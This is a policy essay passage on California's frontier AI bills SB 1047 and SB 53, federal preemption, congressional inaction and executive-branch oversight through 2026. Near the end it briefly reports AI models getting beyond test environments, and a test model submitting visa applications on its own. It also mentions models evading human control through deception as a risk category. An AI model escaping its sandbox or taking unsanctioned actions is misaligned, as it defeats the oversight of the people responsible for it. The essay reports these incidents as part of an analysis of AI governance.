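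The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the act did not apply, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Senate Republicans got around these opinions by adopting a new interpretation of the chamber's procedures, and the three resolutions passed by slim majorities. President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025. The act also prevents an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so a later president could not simply grant the waivers again.

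California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the waivers were never rules and that the resolutions violated the separation of powers and the principles of federalism (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" under an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). In July the Ninth Circuit let three trade groups for carmakers and dealers join the defense. The case was still pending in November.

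The EPA tried again in June 2026 with four more waivers, one of them from 2009. This time California sued before Congress voted. On September 2, Judge Howell granted a preliminary injunction. She wrote that the agency was asking her "to engage in Orwellian doublethink" by treating the waivers as rules in its reports to Congress while denying in court that it had reclassified anything. According to the California Attorney General's Office, her order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). On November 4, senior Republican senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, asked an appeals court to overturn the injunction. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers, as Shepardson reported.

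Congress could not use the same maneuver against SB 53. California passed that law under its own police power, so there is no federal waiver to cancel, and overriding it would take an ordinary act of Congress. But the episode weakens the most reassuring version of the car precedent, in which the federal government tolerates California's lead because both sides benefit. That arrangement lasted for more than half a century, but its survival came to depend on which party controlled the Senate.

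### Why two defenders of California's laws opposed this one

In their August 19 letter to Speaker Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had acted "vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from preemption, despite intense opposition in Congress and industry. But they added that state legislatures should defer to federal efforts "when the federal interest is substantial," as with the subjects of SB 1047.

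In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a federal privacy bill that would have overridden most of California's law. Eshoo and another California Democrat, Nanette Barragán, cast the two votes against it. Eshoo proposed making the bill a federal floor that states could exceed, but she lost. "I had my head handed to me on a platter," she said (Los Angeles Times, *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections*, 2022). Pelosi, then Speaker, also said the bill should not override California's law. Two years later, Eshoo, Barragán and Pelosi all opposed SB 1047.

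Most of the letter to Rivas was about whether the bill was sound. The two members wrote that the tests and standards it depended on were badly underdeveloped. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and worried that large companies would use their influence over the rules to entrench themselves. They gave much less space to the case for deference. After consulting their expert staff, they had concluded that the bill's approach would be "adverse to the national interest". They added that Congress had to promote innovation as well as prevent harm, that America's lead over China was not guaranteed, and that the federal government would have to negotiate other countries' compliance.

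The federal government has a substantial interest in AI, but it also has one in the areas covered by the laws they had defended. It has regulated car emissions since the 1960s, and both cars and personal data constantly cross state lines. The argument that states should defer to "federal legislative efforts" was stronger for privacy in 2022, when a bill had nearly unanimous support in committee, than for frontier safety in 2024, when Congress had nothing comparable. Eshoo could fairly say that the privacy bill was weaker than California's law, but on frontier models there was no federal rule for California to defer to.

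Competition with China is a better argument for federal control, because losing a lead in AI might harm the whole country in a way that a weaker privacy law would not. But a federal law with the same duties would slow developers just as much as a state law. The argument therefore favors federal control only if Congress would weigh the national interest more carefully than California's legislature, which had strong reasons of its own not to damage an industry that pays so much of the state's taxes.

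The negotiation point is the best of the three. California cannot sign a treaty, and a president trying to agree on common safety rules with Beijing might not want a state to have set different ones. But climate change also requires international agreement, and the two members had defended California's power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. A state law does not prevent a treaty, and if the United States made one, Congress could replace California's rules with it.

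They supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and called its public reporting requirements a positive change, which counts against dividing state and federal authority by subject. Those provisions applied to the same developers and dangers as the rest of the bill. If frontier safety belonged to Congress, California should not have been legislating on whistleblower protections or public reporting either.

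The letter is more persuasive as an objection to particular duties that Lofgren and Eshoo thought premature. When Lofgren welcomed the veto, she made the two arguments separately, saying that a framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data and that she "also" believed the issue belonged at the federal level, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). A principled rule might let states regulate dangers that fall mainly on their own residents, such as smog and privacy violations, and leave dangers that everyone shares, such as engineered viruses, to the federal government. Lofgren and Eshoo did not propose this rule, which would have required them to give up state regulation of greenhouse gases because everyone shares that danger too.

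### The people who cannot vote in California

Another objection to any rule that spreads from one state is that people elsewhere have no say in it. People in Ohio do not elect California's legislators, yet a California standard may change the products they buy. The oil refiners also raised this objection, saying that California's electric car rules would raise prices for all new car buyers, "not just" those in the state.

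The usual reply is that nobody forces a company to sell in California. If a company chooses to, and finds it cheaper to follow California's rule everywhere, the company made the decision that affects Ohio. In the pork case, *Ross*, the Supreme Court accepted that one state's rule for its own market may have large effects elsewhere. Ohioans also use models shaped by the decisions of OpenAI's board and the European Parliament, neither of which they elect.

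The reply that companies can choose not to sell in California is valid within limits, but it fits SB 1047 badly. The bill's duties applied to training as well as selling, so a company in San Francisco could not have avoided them by refusing to sell to Californians. A version limited to releases in California would have given companies more of a choice, but the customer in Ohio would still not have made that choice.

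A better answer to the objection is that Ohioans have representatives in Congress, which can override California. But the objection also applies to federal decisions, since some voters lose whichever government decides. Californians approved a stronger privacy law by ballot in 2020, and in the California State Assembly's *Federal Preemption of California's Landmark Privacy Law* (2022), the speaker of the Assembly warned Pelosi that federal preemption would undermine "the will of California voters". Congress voted to let California go first on cars, so people in other states had consented through their own representatives, but it had not voted to allow or forbid California's lead on frontier models.

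## Congressional inaction as a reason for states to act

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to Congress on frontier models. Supporters of SB 1047 replied that Congress had passed no law regulating these models and was unlikely to pass one soon. This became their main answer to the claim that AI safety is a federal matter, and Senator Scott Wiener was still using it in 2026.

### The argument in four steps

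Wiener never set the argument out formally, but his letters and statements amount to this:

1. Frontier models pose a serious risk to the public, and the danger is near.
2. Congress is the best body to regulate that risk.
3. Congress has not done so and probably will not do so in time.
4. If Congress will not act in time, a state that can reduce the risk should.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener described the risk that models could help people create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid. Lofgren had told him four days earlier that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. The case for state action depends as much on how soon the danger would arrive as on how severe it would be. If it were 20 years away, ten more Congresses could address it, and California would have little reason to act.

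Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in a letter to Newsom on August 21, 2024, that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years (Anthropic, 2024). It thought the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle such risks, but feared that congressional action "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". Anthropic believed the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

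Much of OpenAI's letter argued that a federal law would be better than a state one, and Wiener conceded this too. "I agree that ideally Congress would handle this," he said in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). But he disagreed with OpenAI about whether a federal law was coming, and was skeptical that Congress would act.

The four steps justify passing SB 1047 only if the bill would also have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Lofgren and Eshoo objected mainly that the tests and standards behind the bill were not ready, and gridlock in Congress is not a reply to that objection. Wiener replied separately that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will "never enact any legislation at all".

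### What Congress had done about technology

Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He listed data privacy, harm from social media, and net neutrality as failures. Gandhi of Encode Justice listed the same failures and also named the TikTok ban as the exception.

The floppy disk line is a slight exaggeration. Floppy disks were still common in the 1990s, when Congress passed its main internet laws, including the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress later passed narrow laws that restricted spam email in 2003 and, in 2018, removed some of the websites' protection in cases involving sex trafficking. In August 2024 the country still had no general statute on any of Wiener's three subjects.

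Congress had come close to passing laws on privacy, children's online safety and net neutrality. The full House never voted on the privacy bill that Eshoo had opposed in committee in 2022, and the committee canceled its vote on a successor bill in June 2024. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 less than two weeks before Wiener wrote to Lofgren, but the House never brought it to the floor. In 2019 the House voted to restore net neutrality rules, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

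The TikTok law of April 2024 required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores. Gandhi wrote that it "barely scratches the surface" of the technology landscape. The law is narrow, but it supports leaving regulation to Congress more than he allowed. The president signed it about seven weeks after the bill was introduced, which shows that Congress can move quickly against a technology company when both parties see a threat to national security. Wiener described the dangers of frontier models in similar terms.

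### The AI bills before Congress in 2024

Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted 158 bills mentioning AI in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and that none became a comprehensive AI law. The count is weak evidence of paralysis because most bills fail in any legislature, and many of these had little to do with safety. A count of 1,000 state bills is weak evidence of a patchwork for the same reason.

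OpenAI told Wiener that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". It named three that it supported, the first three in the table. The other bills in the table are the main proposals that would have imposed duties on AI companies.

| Proposal | What it would have done | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give AISI a basis in statute and develop voluntary standards | Reached the Senate calendar on December 18, 2024; no floor vote |
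| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers access to shared computing and data | Approved by a House committee in September 2024; reached the Senate calendar on December 17; no floor vote |
| NSF AI Education Act | Fund training in AI | Approved by a Senate committee; no floor vote |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require reports and risk assessments for AI used in high-stakes settings | Reached the Senate calendar on December 18, 2024; no floor vote |
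| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | License developers of advanced models through an independent body | Its authors did not turn it into a bill in that Congress |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Oversee frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks | Introduced as a bill in December 2024 |

Every bill that had not passed expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. According to records such as FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the Senate bills were added to the list of business awaiting a vote about two weeks before the deadline and went no further. Plural Policy's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the House version had 69 sponsors and passed committee on a voice vote, so the bill did not fail for lack of support.

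None of the three bills OpenAI named would have regulated frontier models or required developers to test a model or write a safety protocol. Even the bill most closely related to safety covered voluntary standards, according to its first title in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024). OpenAI offered the bills as evidence that Washington was dealing with the problem, but they support Wiener's view at least as well.

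The Accountability Act was more demanding and had serious backing. GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists among the sponsors John Thune, who became the Senate's Republican leader the next January, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But the act was mainly about how organizations use AI. The two frameworks dealt directly with the most capable models, and neither got a committee vote. When SB 1047 was vetoed, the House Science Committee had recently approved nine bills, but nothing with SB 1047's scope had passed any committee, as KQED's *California Blinks* reported.

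Wiener was right in 2024 that Congress had not acted. His prediction that it probably would not act was harder to judge, but it has held up so far, since Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier developers more than two years later. Anthropic's longest estimate runs out in August 2027.

### Deadlock, delay and indifference

A legislature can fail to pass a law for different reasons. Its members may want to regulate but be unable to agree on how, they may have considered the problem and decided that it is too early to act, or they may not care.

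Wiener's argument is strongest if Congress has failed to act because of deadlock. If most members want some protection but cannot agree on a bill, a state that acts does not contradict any judgment by Congress. Waiting is also unlikely to help, because more evidence about the danger will not settle disputes such as whether people should be able to sue.

Wiener conceded that Congress was the better regulator, so if Congress has chosen to wait, its view about when to regulate should also carry some weight. A state that legislates anyway is putting its own judgment ahead of Congress's. The state may still be right, particularly if its evidence is newer or its residents would suffer much of the harm from the delay, but it has to argue that waiting is a mistake, not just point out that no federal law exists.

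If Congress has not acted because it is indifferent, the state has more freedom, since there is no considered judgment to respect. But indifference does not show that Congress would refuse if somebody made the case to it. It may also mean that members doubt the danger is real, in which case the state has to defend that first step of its argument before it can rely on the third.

Members of Congress were paying attention to AI in 2024. Lofgren and Eshoo cited fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 that had AI's risks as a major focus. They had also helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they credited with leading to the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The House had a bipartisan task force on AI. But hearings and research programs do not restrain developers, so this record does not rebut the claim that Congress had failed to regulate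 AI.

There is good evidence that Congress delayed deliberately. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law "at this time". *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Office of Nancy Pelosi, 2024) described Congress as still reviewing "if and what standards and guardrails" it should legislate. The word "if" means that, after two years of work, Congress had not yet decided whether to regulate at all.

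Congress was also somewhat deadlocked over AI legislation. When the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, tried to remove the provision that would have established AISI in law, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. The committee approved the bill anyway. Since even a voluntary testing institute met this opposition, a bill with mandatory duties and fines would have been much harder to pass.

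Wiener's comparison with privacy, social media and net neutrality is therefore weaker than it seems. In those areas, one chamber or a key committee had voted for a law and the rest of Congress had blocked it. On frontier safety, many members had not decided what they wanted. Lofgren and Eshoo could say that they had thought their own view through, but they could not speak for Congress. Both were Democrats in a Republican-controlled House, and Congress had voted neither to regulate nor to wait.

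### Whether inaction gives a state any power

Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for a16z in 2025, objected that states cannot treat federal inaction as a "blank check". They acknowledged that there were more than 100 state AI laws in 2024 and no federal ones, but argued that the dormant commerce clause applies whether or not Congress has legislated, so congressional inaction does not authorize a state to govern the national market.

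Congress can consent to a state law that would otherwise violate the dormant commerce clause, but courts require that consent to be unmistakably clear, and inaction does not count as consent. If the Constitution barred California from applying SB 1047 to a model developed in Seattle that nobody offered in California, congressional gridlock would not have changed that.

This point doesn't answer Wiener, though, because California never needed Congress to give it power. States legislate under their own police power, and Congress's failure to act is a reason for them to use it. Wiener wrote that the state had "a duty to use our authority", meaning authority it already had. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves accept that states may use their police powers against harmful local uses of AI.

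A state keeps its authority even if federal officials would prefer it to wait. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that displacing state law ordinarily takes an act of Congress or a court ruling in a particular case, not just a federal policy preference. Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have understood this, since they asked California to defer but did not claim that it had to.

### Encode Justice's reply: Congress can always step in

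Gandhi replied that if the House Democrats thought state rules were inappropriate, they should write a federal law aimed at the same risks. Preemption "exists precisely for this purpose", so Congress could override California's law or build on it whenever it chose.

This makes a state law look low-risk. If the law works, the country gains some protection while it waits for Congress to act, and if it fails, Congress can replace it. Gandhi was right that Congress has the legal power to do so.

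His reply is in tension with the rest of his letter, which describes a Congress unable to act on technology for decades. A Congress too divided to regulate AI may also be too divided to repeal a bad state law, so the more confident supporters are that Congress will not act, the less they can cite its power to intervene as reassurance.

The tension is real, but it does not refute his argument. Overriding a single state law can be easier than designing a national system, especially when a large industry wants the law overridden. Congress quickly overrode Vermont's food-labeling law, for example. But attempts in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI failed in Congress despite White House support. A developer burdened by a bad California law therefore could not count on Congress to override it quickly, and California legislators had reason to draft as if their law might last.

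### Whether a state law makes a federal one more likely

TechTarget's *California bill veto might push Congress to act on AI* suggested that the gap left by the veto could pressure Congress to fill it. If that is right, SB 1047 would have relieved that pressure by making the problem look solved.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thought instead that the bill "would have spurred Congress to act", as he said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), and that it could also have gained some time. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills, and Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Roll Call to expect "a growing chorus of calls" for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

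A little arithmetic shows when this disagreement matters. Let F be the benefit of a good federal law, and S the benefit of a state law if no federal law replaces it. Let p be the chance that Congress acts if the state does nothing, and q the chance if the state passes its law. Then:

expected benefit if the state waits = p × F

expected benefit if the state acts = q × F + (1 − q) × S

Suppose the federal law is worth 100 and the state law 60. If Congress has a 30 percent chance of acting, waiting is worth 30. Passing the state law is worth at least 60, even if it eliminates any chance of a federal one. If Congress has a 70 percent chance of acting, waiting is worth 70, and the state does better to wait only if its law would cut that chance below 25 percent. The worry that a state law would reduce pressure on Congress is therefore serious only for someone who expects Congress to act, and Wiener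 doubted that it would.

The calculation leaves out a worse outcome, in which a state law provokes Congress into passing a weak law that forbids the states to do more. The public could then have less protection than the state law gave it, which is roughly what happened with Vermont's labeling law.

Events since 2024 have not supported either prediction. Congress did not pass a frontier safety law in the year after the veto, when no state had one, or after three states passed their own. State laws have created pressure in Washington, but much of it has been to stop the states rather than to put duties on developers.

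### After the veto

Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats). Pelosi praised Newsom on X within an hour, writing that "AI springs from California". Neither could promise federal legislation, and TechTarget reported that Congress was unlikely to act before President Biden's term ended.

Advocates tried to hold the bill's opponents in Congress to their word. That Thursday, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, wrote to Pelosi and other California members who had asked for the veto. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* explains that the group asked them to lead on national policy, beginning with whistleblower protections, which the members had said they supported. This was a shrewd place to start, because the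 members could not object that the science was immature. California enacted such protections for frontier developers' employees a year later, in SB 53.

Anthropic also repeated its earlier argument when it endorsed SB 53. It still preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

### Wiener's argument in 2026

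By February 2026, Wiener was objecting that Congress might block state AI regulation without regulating AI itself. Speaking in Washington, he called this absurd and again listed privacy, net neutrality and social media as examples of congressional inaction, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*.

That combination might be unwise, but it is not absurd, because Congress could conclude that any regulation of frontier models was premature and consistently apply that conclusion to the states. If both chambers passed such an act, they would have decided not to regulate, and Wiener would have to argue that their decision was wrong rather than that Congress had failed to make one. His complaint about inaction is much stronger against members who say they want safety rules, cannot agree on any, and would block the states in the meantime.

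Wiener wants Congress to act but does not want the states to stop. He said that SB 53 would be a "good national standard" but should not be "the exclusive approach", which shows how little he had conceded in 2024.

In November 2026, Wiener won the election for Pelosi's seat in the House. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he supports a strong federal AI regulator and mandatory testing and audits, but opposes broad preemption because states serve as laboratories for policy. He pointed to a proposal by Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Wiener had hoped Congress would act decisively before the end of the year, but said that did not appear to be happening.

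Scott Wiener described himself as only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, citing its poor record on the technology industry. Lotz (2026) reports in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that he was calling for such action in December. He will be a first-term member in a chamber of 435, and Pho (2026) cautions in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that having written the first state AI safety law does not guarantee him influence there.

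## Federal executive oversight as an alternative to state law

Opponents of SB 1047 could point to the executive branch as well as Congress. By 2024 it was already collecting information about frontier models under an order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. OpenAI praised that order in its letter to Wiener, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the bill "would duplicate the federal efforts". If the executive branch was already providing adequate oversight, it mattered much less that Congress had passed no law.

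### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already provided. Biden's order based its reporting rules for frontier models on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense.

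*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were models that helped non-experts make biological weapons, automated powerful cyberattacks or evaded human control through deception.

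A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the runs and the weights against attack. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any safety measures it had taken.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster had to report its location and capacity if the machines sat in one data center, had very fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, but a month is more realistic because real training runs might achieve 40 percent of the theoretical speed.

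The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and the secure development of powerful models. It required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce set up AISI within NIST to do much of the department's share of this work.

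In August 2024, on the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

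Biden's executive order gave the government information but little power to act on it. Its reporting rules did not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. Biden could not create a new duty of care or give injured people a right to sue by executive order, because only a legislature or a court can do that. The reporting duty was mandatory, and the Defense Production Act provides penalties for willfully withholding required information, but any later president could revoke the order.

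### How SB 1047 drew on federal work

The bill used the order's figure of 10^26 operations, and its definition of a computing cluster had the same connection speed and the same capacity, as the text in AGORA shows. It left out the lower threshold for biological models and the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data center. It also added the $100 million cost threshold, which would have made the state and federal definitions drift apart. A newly trained model had to pass both of the bill's tests, so before 2027:

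operations needed for coverage = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 covered it, while the federal threshold would not change. The federal order would have covered a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, but SB 1047 would not. Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small, specialized models therefore applied less to the federal order, although the order only required reports about them.

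Several clauses tied the bill to federal agencies. Developers and cluster operators had to "consider" applicable guidance from AISI and NIST, along with industry best practices. The state had to take federal thresholds into account when it reset its own, and its audit rules and guidance had to be consistent, "at a minimum", with what the two bodies issued. But a developer could not escape liability just by following federal guidance. The bill did not list doing so among the factors for judging reasonable care, though it would surely have helped a developer in court.

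The exemption for federal contracts was narrow. If a Defense Department contract had barred a developer from showing classified test results to the auditor that California required, the contract would have prevailed, but only for the product it covered. The developer would still have had to comply fully with the bill for the version it sold to the public, even if the military had used the model first. The bill's preemption clause would have mattered even less, because an executive order that mostly required reports displaced very little state law.

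### Whether the bill duplicated federal efforts

The Chamber did not say which federal efforts it meant. Executive Order 14110 was the main one that placed binding duties on frontier developers, and it only partly overlapped with SB 1047.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Give the results to the federal government | Assess the model before release and keep records |
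| Theft of a model | Describe the protections in place | Put reasonable protections in place |
| A model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban on release | No release |
| Computing clusters | Report their location and capacity | Identify customers able to train a covered model |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2026 |
| Published documents | None required from developers | Redacted safety protocol and audit report |

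A developer could have used one set of tests for both governments, so the duplication was mostly paperwork. The expensive parts of the bill, such as the audit and the duty to withhold a dangerous model, had no federal equivalent. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan endorsed the bill as one that "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off", and the table supports his view more than the Chamber's.

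OpenAI described the order as including "a series of voluntary commitments" that the company had signed on to. That description did not fit the reporting duties, which were mandatory. Even if it had been accurate, it would have undercut the complaint about duplication, because a binding law does not duplicate a promise that a company is free to break. OpenAI also acknowledged, by supporting the Future of AI Innovation Act, that Congress had not yet backed AISI.

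OpenAI made a stronger argument about staff, warning that states competing with the federal government for scarce talent would dilute already limited expertise. California and AISI would have been hiring from the same small group of people. The legislature had reduced this problem by removing the Frontier Model Division and relying on federal guidance, but the private auditors would have needed similar experts.

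### The order's revocation and the end of AISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required the developers to report quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

AISI survived the revocation because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it. In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and gave it a mission that put less weight on safety in general and more on national security and helping American companies. It continued to test models under voluntary agreements after the mandatory reporting ended. In May 2026 companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release, with CAISI coordinating the work, according to the Washington Examiner's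 *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers' duties under it would have continued after AISI was renamed CAISI, but its references to AISI's guidance would have used an outdated name. California's first audit rules were due by January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the renaming, and the bill did not mention a successor to AISI. The problem would have been small, because a court would probably have treated CAISI as the same body, and the bill also named NIST, of which CAISI is a part.

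A change in the guidance itself could have caused more trouble if it had conflicted with a California rule. If CAISI had advised developers never to give outsiders access to a model's weights, because that makes theft easier, a state rule requiring auditors to have such access might have been inconsistent with federal guidance, and therefore invalid under California's own law. If CAISI had published nothing on audits, California would have been free to write its own rules. If it had published weak guidance, the words "at a minimum" suggest that the state could have demanded more.

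The clauses in SB 1047 meant to prevent conflict with federal law would have let a federal agency narrow California's rules just by publishing a document. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because a state office decides whether a federal reporting standard is good enough to accept.

### Early access to new models

The Trump administration returned to the subject on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified process to decide which models were "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier outline had a 90-day window, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

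The review is formally voluntary. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit system would have needed statutory authority, which the order did not invoke, and that courts would have blocked it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with laying the groundwork for a workable regulatory system but faults it for not making that system mandatory.

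Other observers doubted that companies were free to refuse. Later in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

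The two views are compatible. The order does not let officials punish a company for declining a review, but a company that has seen the government act against a competitor may agree to one anyway. Such pressure can restrain a developer quickly, but it gives the developer no published rule to follow. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that a company had broken a public law.

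The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to enforce a request for information about the framework.

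Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows how widely the objection was shared. Its 28 signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which wants Congress rather than the states to lead on AI. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret. But they argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

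The review may also miss some of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Under Biden's order, the government collected test results on biological weapons and on models' ability to replicate themselves, while Trump's order selects models for review by their cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at hacking might not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps, including developers that decline to take part and reviews too short to find a problem.

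### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, exactly two years after Newsom's veto, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed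 to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which a model got beyond its test environment.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The document creates no new legal requirement, though it allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.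 There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

These promises resemble part of SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. The bill's audits would have started a year earlier, followed state rules and produced published reports. Auditors could have been fined for breaking the rules intentionally or recklessly. The accord leaves far more to the companies. If a company publicly and falsely claimed to have met a commitment, a federal or state agency might be able to sue it for deceiving the public. But that case would be about the false claim, so a company could avoid it by not claiming to have met the commitment.

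The table compares the federal arrangements with SB 53, the California law now in force.

| Arrangement | Does it bind developers? | Who can enforce it? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's reporting rules, 2023–2025 | Yes, until revoked | Federal government, under the Defense Production Act | The rules, but not the companies' reports |
| AISI and CAISI testing | Only as far as a company agrees | CAISI cannot fine a developer | Whatever CAISI or the company chooses to publish |
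| June 2026 access framework | Not on paper | Nobody, under the order itself | The order, but not the framework |
| September 2026 accord | No | Nobody directly | The commitments and their deadlines |
| SB 53 | Yes | California's Attorney General | Developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models |

### Speed, expertise and staying power

Executive oversight can move faster than a legislature. According to Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force told AI companies in October 2026 to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents would probably not have covered the episode, because it applies mainly to deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. Legislators would need months to widen that requirement.

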